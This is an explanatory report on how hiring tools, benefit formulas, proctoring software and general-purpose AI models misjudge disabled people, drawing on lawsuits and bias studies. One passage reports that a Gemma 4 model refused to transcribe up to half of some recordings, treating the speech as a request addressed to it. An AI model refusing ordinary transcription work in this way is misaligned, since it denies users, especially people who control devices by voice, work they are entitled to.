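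HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive, a trade publication, that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment." Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. The ACLU's evidence that AI was used is indirect, since D.K. inferred from the return address and generic wording of her feedback that HireVue's software had written it. If HireVue is right, the claim about automated scoring is false, but the claim about captions does not depend on AI. The complaint asked state and federal agencies to act on these allegations but does not establish that they are true.

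The same document alleges a clearer scoring error. In an earlier job at Intuit, D.K. answered customers' calls while software measured how closely she followed a script. She and her manager worked out that it rated her poorly because it misrecognised her words. She was told that Intuit could not correct the measurement, and the company moved her to text chat. A similar error would be much harder to spot in an answer to an open interview question, because there is no script to compare it with.

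### Timed games and aptitude tests

Games and aptitude tests typically record how quickly and accurately a person makes choices, and convert this into scores for abilities such as memory or reasoning. A disability can slow a response before, during or after the thinking that the test is meant to measure. Trewin's applicant with a screen reader loses time before that thinking begins, and someone with limited hand movement loses time after it.

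Intuit told D.K. by email that it timed its assessment, which also included essay and multiple-choice questions, to see whether she could "find the correct answer under a time constraint", as the role would require. That may justify some time pressure for someone who deals with customers in a hurry, but it doesn't show that a particular limit matches the job. An applicant who has to decipher faulty captions also spends some of the time on a task the employer never meant to test.

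A designer could try to separate slow movement from slow thinking by timing each player on a task that needs no thought, such as pressing a lit button, and subtracting that time. This assumes the delay is the same in both tasks, so it would work poorly for someone whose tremor worsens under pressure.

The legal complaints contain little direct evidence about disabled test-takers. The ACLU has challenged gridChallenge, a cognitive test sold by the consulting company Aon. According to Legal Dive, the disparities the ACLU cites come from Aon's own research and concern average scores by race. They do not show how the test works for people who have a tremor or use a screen reader.

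### Personality and emotion tests

The ACLU has filed a complaint about Aon's personality test, ADEPT-15, with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. It argues that the test uses people's descriptions of themselves to measure traits, such as positivity, emotional awareness and liveliness, that are not clearly necessary for most jobs and that overlap with the medical understanding of autism, depression and anxiety. The ACLU has also filed charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission against Aon and an employer on behalf of an autistic applicant, according to the ACLU of Florida.

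On a personality test, someone with depression who answers honestly that they seldom feel cheerful is reporting a symptom, and may lose points for it. But the content of the questions does not show how many qualified people the test rejects. Measuring that would require scores from disabled and non-disabled people, along with evidence of how well each did the job. According to the ACLU, Aon's video interview looks for remarks that indicate the same personality traits, so it does not provide an independent check.

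Some hiring software tries to infer an applicant's feelings from their face. Emotify, sold by Criteria Corporation, instead has applicants match other people's faces to descriptions of emotions. On 6 October 2026 the ACLU (2026) and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria. They allege that Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism, so using it before a job offer is probably a forbidden medical inquiry and may also screen out qualified autistic people. The ACLU's announcement includes no pass rates for autistic applicants, no response from Criteria and no finding by the state.

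The two allegations need different evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 1,000 applicants are autistic, and that the test rejects half of them but only 10 per cent of everyone else. It would reject 10 autistic applicants and 98 others. A low score would be weak evidence of autism, since more than nine in ten people with low scores would not be autistic. But the test would still reject autistic applicants at five times the rate of other applicants. A vendor could truthfully say that its product does not diagnose autism and still have to defend it under the screen-out rule.

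That defence would depend on the job. Recognising distress in a face might matter for a counsellor, but the vendor would still have to show that matching posed pictures to words predicts how well someone does it. The skill has much less to do with bookkeeping.

### Remote proctoring

Universities and employers use proctoring software to watch people taking tests at home. It typically analyses webcam video and microphone audio, and flags moments when someone looks away, moves unusually or leaves the picture, or when it detects another voice. None of these is cheating in itself. A blind person may not face the screen, someone with Tourette syndrome may make sudden movements, and the software may register a screen reader as a second voice.

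Guo and colleagues described the same problem in bot-detection systems. In its announcement about Criteria, the ACLU also mentions the company's AI proctoring and video tools. It warns that such technology can perform worse for disabled applicants, but gives no error rates.

A flag is also weaker evidence against someone with a disability that often triggers false flags. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 test takers cheat, and the software flags 80 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest people. It will flag about 58 people, of whom 8, or roughly one in seven, cheated. Suppose it also flags 60 per cent of honest people with a particular movement disorder. If people with the disorder cheat, and are caught, at the same rates as everyone else, only about one in 75 of those flagged will have cheated. A reviewer who gives every flag the same weight will wrongly suspect a far larger share of people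 with the disorder. Replaying the video may not help, because it will show the same movements that triggered the flag.

### The Workday litigation

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that every employer rejected him, once within an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

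The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications, so 100 rejections in a row would be unusual for an average applicant. But some jobs are far more competitive than others, and it is impossible to tell from the rejections alone whether race, age, disability or something else was responsible. A quick rejection at night suggests that the decision was automated, but not what rule the system applied.

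*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, a lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, covers race, sex, age and disability, and two plaintiffs' disability claims rest on different theories. Mobley alleges that many employers required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on it. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let his ADA claim of disparate impact proceed and held that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers. She dismissed the claims that it had discriminated intentionally. At that stage a judge has to assume that the alleged facts are true, so she did not decide whether the tests disadvantaged him.

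Jill Hughes, who joined the case later, is a cancer survivor with asthma. Judge Lin dismissed her claim in March 2026 because it made "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products disadvantaged people with physical disabilities, but allowed her to try again, HR Dive (2026) reported. The new version alleges that the tools use signs of illness in an application, namely gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment.

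In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing thought the original claim weak, doubting that screening software could reveal that someone had cancer or asthma. But a model could disadvantage Hughes without identifying any illness if it lowered scores for gaps in employment. The plaintiffs still have to show that Workday's tools did this. In June 2026 the judge allowed the revised claim to go ahead but made no finding that the software was biased. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that the dispute was over whether the new allegations stayed within the permission she had given.

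In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, including people alleging disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on 10 November, and the hearing is due on 9 March 2027. The court has approved only one group so far, and only preliminarily. That group is a collective of applicants alleging age discrimination. More than 15,000 people have joined it, and Workday wants the court to dissolve it. Reports that the case has "cleared class certification" refer to this group, not the disability claims.

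Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions and that its tools are not trained to use or identify characteristics such as disability. It also points out, in filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison makes it harder to attribute any one rejection to the software, but it cannot rule out an effect on rejection rates, because rejection is the most common result either way.

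The disputed features match applications to vacancies or find past applicants for recruiters. None is a personality test, so Mobley's original disability theory fits them poorly. Hughes's theory fits better because a gap in a work history could affect how well an application matches a vacancy.

### The case for consistent scoring

Vendors' best argument is that human interviewers are often worse. Colin Killick, who directs the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, supported the complaint against Criteria by pointing out that employers routinely reject well-qualified autistic people for avoiding eye contact or small talk, and those are mostly human judgements. Software can ask everyone the same questions, apply the same criteria and ignore eye contact, without fatigue or personal dislike affecting the result.

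Consistent scoring helps most applicants, but it can make matters worse for someone the scoring method misjudges. Suppose the pass mark is 5, and two applicants both deserve a 6. Interviewers' scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the software's with one of 0.5. Both methods deduct two points from the second applicant for a disability that doesn't affect the job.

| Applicant | Chance of passing with an interviewer | Chance of passing with software |
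| --- | --- | --- |
| No deduction | 75% | 98% |
| Two-point deduction | 25% | 2% |

The software is no more biased than the interviewers, but it nearly eliminates the second applicant's chance because its scores vary less, whereas an interviewer's random error sometimes works in the applicant's favour. Retesting would not expose the problem, because the applicant would get almost the same low score and the software would look excellent by the usual measure of consistency.

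Lucky errors are poor protection, and once a developer finds the deduction, it is easier to remove from one program than from the habits of a thousand interviewers. But developers may not look for it. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Law360 that vendors "tend to completely ignore" their products' effects on disabled people. That is an advocate's opinion, and HireVue says its own researchers do study ability.

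Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, recommends that employers evaluate a tool on their own data and check that disabled people can use it (Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, in *Our Tech, Our Future*). An employer's data may include very few disabled applicants, and it rarely shows how rejected applicants would have performed. It can, however, show how existing employees have performed. By the ACLU's account, Intuit had five tax seasons of D.K.'s work to compare with an assessment that took her about three hours.

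## Care and benefits: formulas that allot support to disabled people

Everyone the state assesses for a public home-care programme for disabled people has a disability, so the designers of its formulas can hardly overlook disability altogether, but they can still miss unusual combinations of needs. In such a programme, the atypical person is someone whose combination of needs the formula does not fit, even though each need may be common.

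The best-documented cases come from Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, which the federal government and the states fund together. States can use it to pay for help at home for people who would otherwise qualify for care in an institution. If a formula allots someone too little help, they may go without meals or have to move into a nursing home.

### Arkansas: from questionnaire to weekly hours

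*ARChoices*, a Legal Aid of Arkansas guide by the lawyers who represented people whose hours of care fell, explains how the state's system worked. Until 2013 a nurse from the Arkansas Department of Human Services visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of help they should get. The department then introduced ArPath, a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but nurses still set the hours. In 2016 the department replaced the nurses' decision with a set of rules called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs).

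Under the new system, the nurse still asked the questions and scored the answers. For a task such as eating or getting on and off the toilet, the score ran from 0 for independent to 6 for totally dependent. Only about 60 items affected the result. Software used them to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. It followed a kind of flowchart based on diagnoses, treatments such as a ventilator, and how much help the person needed with everyday tasks.

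The groups came from interRAI, an international network of health researchers, but the state chose the hours. According to Legal Aid, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those figures.

Giving everyone in a group the same hours works only if they need similar amounts of help. Suppose 98 of the 100 people in a group need 30 hours a week and the other two need 50. The average need is 30.4 hours, so an allowance of 30 looks about right, but it leaves two people each 20 hours short every week. Sharp boundaries between groups add to the problem. Some people in Arkansas lost dozens of hours a month because they scored three instead of four on a single item.

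### Who lost hours, and why

A department review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of beneficiaries, or about 4,000 people, had lost hours. It gave no figures for the size of the cuts, or of the increases other people received. Around 100 people went to Legal Aid. Most of them had been getting at least 40 hours a week and had lost between 20 and 60 per cent of those hours. Legal Aid inferred that the new system hurt the most severely disabled people worst. That is plausible, but people with large cuts are also the most likely to look for a lawyer.

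One of them was Bradley Ledgerwood, a local politician with cerebral palsy whose parents look after him. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) reports that the state had paid for 56 hours of care a week based on a nurse's assessment. He and six others later sued in state court. They had lost an average of 43 per cent of their hours although their conditions had not improved, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017). The lawyers alleged that some plaintiffs had gone without food or sat in their own waste.

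The system cut the hours of nearly half its users, so its failures were not limited to unusual cases. Much of the loss may simply reflect how few hours the state assigned to each group. The weekly maximum rose to 81 hours, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it.

Other errors affected people with particular conditions. Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman, had sued alongside Ledgerwood. In a federal trial in October 2016, Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who developed the RUGs system, worked out her group and got a different answer from the state's software. The software vendor had installed a version of the rules that left out problems related to diabetes, and the state agreed to restore her hours. Fries later told the state that the omission had disadvantaged about 19 per cent of beneficiaries, though he did not consider it an error, because New York used the same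 version.

The vendor did admit a separate mistake in coding cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly gave them too few hours. Coding problems can also keep people out of a programme altogether. *Principles for Fairer, More Responsive Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Machledt and Edwards, 2023) describes a screening tool for home care that systematically found people with cerebral palsy ineligible because its coding instructions did not match the eligibility criteria.

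Even an accurate answer could cause the formula to produce a wrong result. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the cases, described an assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

### What the Arkansas courts decided

In the federal case, *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled in November 2016 that the state had not given Jacobs proper notice. It rejected her claim that the programme lacked ascertainable standards, meaning rules clear enough for people to know how officials will decide. The department changed its notices and continued to use the algorithm.

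Ledgerwood and the others filed the state lawsuit in January 2017, challenging how the department had adopted the new method. A judge temporarily stopped the department from reducing the plaintiffs' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the plaintiffs had shown irreparable harm and a likelihood of winning.

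On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule on it. A week later he repeated the order and told the department to explain why he should not hold it in contempt, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported. The programme then served about 8,800 people. The department responded with an emergency rule. Griffen found it in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned that finding in April 2019, and none of these rulings decided how many hours of care anyone needed.

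The state later replaced the system with an assessment run by the company Optum. By October 2019, legislators had discussed problems with the new assessment at three committee meetings, according to *ARChoices Update* (2019).

### Idaho: a budget built from 733 records

Idaho's formula produced an annual budget in dollars for adults with developmental disabilities. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), in the case *K.W. v. Armstrong*, describes how it worked. An assessor interviewed the participant and usually a relative or guardian, filled in an inventory of needs and entered the answers into a computer form. The software then calculated

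budget = constant + adjustment for each answer

The adjustments could be positive or negative. For one plaintiff, K.C., the constant was $24,476.75. Her age reduced it by $3,190.68, and her living situation added $8,881.87, which brought the total to $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

A formula that adds a separate amount for each need can allot too little when two needs together cost much more than the sum of their separate costs. Suppose it adds $6,000 for frequent seizures and $9,000 for living alone. Both amounts might be right for most people. But someone who has frequent seizures and lives alone may need a carer awake every night, and eight hours a night at $15 an hour costs $43,800 a year. A designer could add an adjustment for that combination, but estimating it would require records from enough people with both needs.

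Idaho had few usable records. The Department of Health and Welfare started with 3,512 from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as clearly wrong. In another 643, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that listed a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 because the rest lacked essential assessment data.

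The court said 66 per cent of the original sample was lost, but that figure is correct only for the records that remained after the first 1,300 were lost. The loss from the full sample of 3,512 was 79 per cent.

The state argued that 733 records were still enough for statistical significance. That may be true of the average adjustments, but 733 records provide little information about rare combinations of needs. If one participant in 500 has a certain combination, a random sample of 733 will contain one or two such people on average, and none nearly a quarter of the time. The surviving records were also not a random sample. The state's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented, which he attributed to a change in its record-keeping.

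State officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants a budget that might be too low. With about 3,600 people in the programme, that is roughly 360 to 540 people. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget. Judge B. Lynn Winmill replied that "averages do not negate specifics". The same objection applies to judging a model by an aggregate metric.

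Idaho once let staff reconsider the tool's figures, and they raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reviewed. People probably asked for a review when they had reason to, so this rate can't be applied to all budgets. The state then abolished the reviews. It also never checked how many people had insufficient budgets, and it did not recalculate the tool every year, although it knew it needed to.

### What the Idaho court ordered

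In March 2016 Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. He also found the appeals process inadequate. A programme manager could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase, and participants who lost at that stage received no reasons. The state also barred them from using the booklet that contained their assessment scores as evidence at hearings, so they could not prove that an assessor had made a mistake.

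He gave the state 90 days to submit four plans:

- to improve the budget tool and test it regularly
- to define "health and safety" and the evidence required
- to let participants see the scoring material and use it in appeals
- to make sure that everyone had a suitable person to help them appeal

But Winmill rejected the plaintiffs' claim that the budget limits were discriminatory on their face, and left open whether cuts would put any particular plaintiff at serious risk of having to enter an institution.

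The parties then settled, and the state agreed to design a new tool with an outside consultant and input from participants. The US District Court for the District of Idaho noted in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al* that this might take two years. The terms also included a written health and safety standard and copies of the scoring booklets for participants, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

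A man with developmental disabilities has sued the state of Nebraska over an assessment system that allegedly uses an algorithm to cut many people's home care (National Health Law Program, *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*).

### France: a score that decides whom to check

France's family benefits fund, the Cnaf, uses a score to choose which households to investigate. The score does not set the amount of a benefit. Cnaf (2026) describes the version it introduced in January 2026 as a way to correct errors, limit overpayments and find money it owes claimants. The fund calculates more than 13 million scores a month, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

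La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and 14 other organisations challenged the system in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Their latest brief, *Mémoire en observations* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026), lists many of the factors that raise a household's score, with the odds ratio for each. A factor with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds of the outcome the model predicts.

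In one part of the model, average benefits above €1,400 a month have an odds ratio of 2.9, and having a child over 19 has an odds ratio of 2.1. Together they multiply the odds by about six. If a household with benefits below €200 and no child over 19 had a predicted risk of 5 per cent, an otherwise similar household with both factors would have a predicted risk of about 24 per cent.

The evidence about disabled recipients is mixed. A coalition statement, the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), names the disability allowance for adults among the factors that raise a score. But the claimants' own brief does not list the allowance among those factors for the current model, so the statement may refer to an older version.

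The claim about families with disabled children has better support. The brief cites an internal Cnaf study from October 2025, which found that recipients of the allowance for disabled children were overrepresented in the top 5 per cent of scores. Cnaf says the study is not reliable enough to prove discrimination.

Households with several benefits have more to report and more chances to make a mistake, so even an accurate score might lead to more investigations of them. Their overrepresentation therefore does not show that the model misjudges them, but they would still bear the burden of extra checks because their support is complicated.

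Staff decide whether to open an investigation, but they receive the files in order of score. They check nearly all of the files in the top 1 per cent, according to minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee quoted in the brief. At the same meeting, Cnaf (2025) recorded a real risk that the law would treat the score as an automated decision even with a person involved, in which case European limits on such decisions could apply.

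The French ombudsman has sent the court an opinion that, according to La Quadrature du Net, confirms serious discrimination. Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. The written phase was then about to close, and La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in the spring. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### Written rules and fitted formulas

Arkansas's software followed a fixed flowchart of written rules. Researchers drew on studies of care to design the groups, but the software was not trained on the state's own cases. For Idaho's tool, officials chose the questions, and statistical software used past records to calculate how many dollars each answer was worth. The French score is also a statistical model, with weights estimated from past files.

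Hand-written rules and fitted formulas can both fail the same person. People who write rules can provide only for the combinations of needs they have thought of, and a fitted formula has little basis for setting support for combinations that rarely appear in its records. Both still produce a precise figure for a person they do not fit.

More and better records could have improved Idaho's estimates, but correcting the cerebral palsy error in Arkansas required somebody to find and rewrite the faulty code. Written rules are in principle easier to inspect, but senior officials in Arkansas testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

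### What human discretion protected

Arkansas defended the change as a move away from favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though recipients said the state had shown no evidence of either. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid also objected to leaving the decision to nurses. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported that, after Griffen's order, an agency official told Arkansas that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

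That view is reasonable, because two nurses might give the same person different hours, and someone who plays down their difficulties or gets on badly with an assessor could lose out. If the budget is limited, giving one person more may also leave less for another. Fries argued that a formula backed by research lets officials do what they can with the resources they have.

A nurse with discretion could respond to an unusual combination of needs without first finding a category for it, for example by allotting more hours to someone whom 30 hours would leave in bed without help. Under the RUGs system, a nurse who saw the same problem could not allot more, and De Liban recalled nurses telling people, "It's not me; it's the computer."

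The formulas still relied on human judgement, because assessors had to score each answer. De Liban said that people in Arkansas received wildly different scores on reassessment although their condition had not changed, whereas Fries said studies suggested that this rarely happened. In Idaho, a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Neither state published a study comparing both its formula and its former assessors with an independent measure of what people needed, so it is unclear which made more errors overall.

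In Idaho, the effect of discretion depended heavily on the form it took. Staff who reconsidered budgets raised most of them, but the programme managers who later heard appeals used their own judgement to apply an undefined standard and did not explain their refusals. Fries had advised Arkansas to phase in any cuts and give staff some room to adjust the results, but by his account in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, officials there did not listen.

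## General-purpose models as judges of unusual people

General-purpose AI models seem to offer some of the flexibility that Arkansas lost when a formula replaced its nurses' judgement. They accept ordinary language, and often images and sound, instead of a fixed list of answers, so someone whose circumstances don't fit a form could explain why. They are also trained on far more material than any employer or state agency holds.

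### From instructions to a score

An organisation can use a general-purpose model as a judge by giving it a transcript, image or file along with written instructions. The model then writes a score, usually with reasons. *Invisible Filters* (2025) describes a typical set-up for job interviews. The researchers replaced names and cities in the transcripts with placeholders, then instructed a language model to rate each transcript on four job-related qualities. The model relied on the wording of those instructions and on whatever it had already learned about good answers, without any training on the employer's past hires.

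A language model writes text in sequence, with each piece depending on what comes before it, so reasons given after a score cannot have influenced that score. Reasons given before the score can affect it, but other features of the transcript that the reasons don't mention may affect it too.

Developers often check such a judge against human raters. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025) compared several models' scores with the average scores of three human evaluators on qualities such as fluency, coherence and grammar, and found that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with them closely. This is weak evidence that the model would score someone who stutters fairly, because average agreement can hide rare errors and the human evaluators may also mark that person down for lack of fluency.

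### Why broad knowledge might help

A general-purpose model has probably learned from many descriptions of how screen readers work and why illness interrupts careers, so it might make sensible allowances for an applicant even if it has no record of anyone similar applying for the job. The applicant can also supply context and answer the model's questions before it decides.

Judging from text could also remove some human prejudice. In *Seeing is Disliking*, Whelpley and May (2022) recorded autistic and non-autistic people in mock job interviews and had them assessed by raters who did not know which candidates were autistic. Raters who watched the videos scored the autistic candidates lower. *Evidence of Bias in Job Interviews* (Summerlin, 2025), a plain-language summary of the study, reports that raters who only read the transcripts scored the autistic candidates higher than the non-autistic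 ones. A model that reads only the transcript cannot penalise someone for avoiding eye contact, although it can still respond to how they phrase their answers.

### Eight speech services and three levels of severity

Slurred speech is a good test of whether broad knowledge makes up for rare input, because general knowledge should help a model identify unclear words. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested four conventional speech recognisers and four multimodal language models, all commercial services, on 17 and 18 September 2025. It used 732 recordings of eight people with dysarthria from TORGO, a public research collection, and did not adapt any of the services to the speakers.

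The table shows the average word error rate (WER) for two of the conventional services and the stronger multimodal model from each of the two companies. Each recording's WER was capped at 100 per cent, as in the Speech Accessibility Project's challenges.

| Service | Type | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AssemblyAI | Conventional | 1.7% | 18.2% | 51.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Conventional | 1.6% | 17.7% | 52.9% |
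| GPT-4o | Multimodal | 0.9% | 17.9% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multimodal | 2.3% | 22.5% | 65.7% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate of the eight systems on mild dysarthria, with an error rate as low as people with typical speech usually get. On severe dysarthria it came third, behind both conventional services in the table. A buyer who chose a service by its results on clear speech would have picked the wrong one for the speakers who were hardest to understand.

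The models' knowledge of language sometimes made their errors harder to spot. When one speaker said "The misguided souls have lost their way", GPT-4o wrote "The soldiers have lost", a grammatical sentence that a reader without the recording would have no reason to doubt. In 38 of the 284 severe recordings, GPT-4o produced fluent text in another language. It turned "Usually minus several buttons" into something resembling Welsh. Gemini 2.5 Flash once wrote about 4,000 words for an eight-word sentence.

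A short instruction to transcribe the English speech word for word stopped much of the language switching. With the best of three such instructions, GPT-4o's error rate on severe dysarthria fell from 60.1 to 52.9 per cent, about the same as Whisper's. The instructions did not help the Gemini models, which had rarely switched language. They raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on moderate dysarthria from 22.5 per cent to as much as 27.1 per cent.

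Only two of the speakers had mild dysarthria, two had moderate and four had severe, so the averages could easily change with different speakers. Within the severe group, GPT-4o got 48 per cent of words wrong for one speaker and 75 per cent for another. Across all eight services, about 10 per cent of the severe recordings had no errors and 28 per cent reached the error-rate ceiling of 100 per cent, so a user could not predict even roughly how well a service would transcribe the next sentence.

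### Telling the model about the speaker

If a model does not recognise dysarthria from the sound, someone could tell it what to expect. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* tested this on ten models that accept sound and text, using 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project. The simplest prompt only asked for a transcript. Others added the speaker's diagnosis or a clinician's ratings of features such as imprecise consonants, slow speech and breathiness.

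The extra information changed the error rates of four of the ten models by less than one percentage point. Five models got significantly worse, including a version of Gemma 4 that writes out its reasoning first. Its word error rate rose by about 20 points. The remaining model, Audio Flamingo 3, seemed to improve enormously, but only because it had been describing the recordings instead of transcribing them when it had no clear instruction. Its results hardly depended on which clinical details it received.

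The researchers then gave two of the models a different speaker's clinical profile, random text of the same length, or extra instructions about transcription. Random text did almost as much harm as the clinical profile, and the extra instructions did the least. The models were therefore reacting to the presence of unfamiliar text in the prompt and making little use of the information about the speaker.

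A follow-up, *Mechanistic Insights into Audio-Language Models for Impaired Speech*, examined the internal computations of a small version of Gemma 4. At one middle layer, the researchers replaced the values the model had computed under the clinical prompt with those it had computed from the audio alone. This removed 57 to 60 per cent of the extra errors. The model had evidently extracted enough information from the audio to do better, but the clinical text had disrupted its later processing.

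When researchers added clinical details, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 refused to transcribe about 24 per cent of recordings, up from 2.4 per cent. It treated the recorded words as a request to itself and replied that it could not carry it out. It refused 52 per cent of short recordings, such as commands to a digital assistant, so this failure would particularly affect people who control devices by voice.

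Training on dysarthric speech helped far more than giving a model clinical information about the speaker. The researchers fine-tuned Voxtral-Small, an open model, on recordings from some speakers and tested it on others. Its word error rate fell from 13.9 to 6.7 per cent without any clinical information. Adding the information brought it to 6.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Even after fine-tuning, the model did equally well with the speaker's own clinical profile and with somebody else's.

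A clinical profile lowered the WER by 11.7 points on recordings where the fine-tuned model got more than 40 per cent of the words wrong from sound alone, but slightly raised it on easy recordings. The researchers suggest using the profile only where it helps. But they identified the hard recordings from the sound-only version's errors, which a real product could not do without the correct transcript. Selecting recordings this way may also exaggerate the benefit. If the two versions simply make different mistakes, the version with the profile will tend to look better on recordings where the sound-only version did badly, and worse where it did well.

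Recordings of the speaker may be more useful context than a description. The same paper cites a system based on Gemini 2.5 Flash that reached a WER of about 5 per cent on the Speech Accessibility Project's challenge data after receiving a few examples of each person's speech. Like the personal models described earlier, this system adapts to each speaker, but the developer does not have to retrain anything.

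### Résumés that mention disability

Speech tests measure whether a model can make out what a person said, but a résumé is already text, so any error comes from how the model interprets it. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment, in which GPT-4 ranked two versions of a graduate student's CV for a real research job. The second version added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a student society membership, all related to disability, so a sensible judge should rank it at least as high as the first.

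They made six such versions and compared each with the original ten times. They then repeated the comparisons with a customised version of GPT-4 instructed to apply principles of inclusion and disability justice. The table shows how often each model ranked the CV with the extra achievements first.

| Condition named in the CV | GPT-4 | Customised GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disability (unspecified) | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
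| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

The researchers also checked that GPT-4 did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability, so the CV's extra length does not explain the result. The results in the separate rows are less certain, because zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in four. The experiment also used only one person's CV and one vacancy. The customised model did much better on deafness but no better on depression, so an employer could not assume that a general instruction to be fair would work equally well for everyone.

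GPT-4 is now an old model, and researchers have since asked slightly different questions. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave five smaller models, including GPT-4o mini, three candidates with the same name, race, gender and stated qualifications. One candidate reported a disability, one reported having none, and one declined to answer. Across 16 occupations, all five models most often chose the candidate who reported no disability. Because the models had to choose one of three equally qualified candidates, even a slight preference could decide nearly every choice. Real applicants are rarely identical, so the same preference might make little difference in practice.

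*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested six larger models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models wrote 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discuss a candidate, and the researchers looked for eight kinds of harmful language, such as doubting a disabled person's competence or treating them as an inspiration. At least one kind appeared in 99.7 per cent of the conversations about disabled candidates. The definitions are broad enough to include the remark that "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else", which many employers would intend as support. The prompts also emphasised the candidate's disability. The study measured how models talk about disabled candidates, not how many they would reject.

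Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) made the widest comparison in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, testing 29 models on 177 occupations. They found that alignment, the part of training meant to make a model behave as people want, increased the penalty for disability by 152 per cent, which would turn a penalty of 2 points into one of about 5. They also found that the models' penalty was substantially smaller than the one human employers impose. A disabled applicant might therefore do better with one of these models than with a typical recruiter, and better still with a model whose alignment training had not increased the penalty.

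None of these later studies repeated Glazko's test on newer models, so they cannot show whether that bias has shrunk. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of how commercial and open models evaluate résumés, warns that findings in the wider literature on demographic bias are mixed and that researchers rarely confirm their method could detect a bias if there were one. Without that check, a result of "no difference" is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

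### Directness, hedging and literal answers

A disability can affect how someone writes or speaks even if they never mention it. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) isolates the effect of style by giving language models interview answers with equivalent content, phrased either confidently or with hedges such as "I think". The models gave the hedged answers lower ratings and more often recommended against advancing the candidate. In *Invisible Filters*, GPT-4o gave Indian interviewees lower scores than British ones on all four qualities it rated, even when the transcripts contained no names or places. This is weaker evidence of an effect of style, because the transcripts came from different people whose answers may also have differed in substance.

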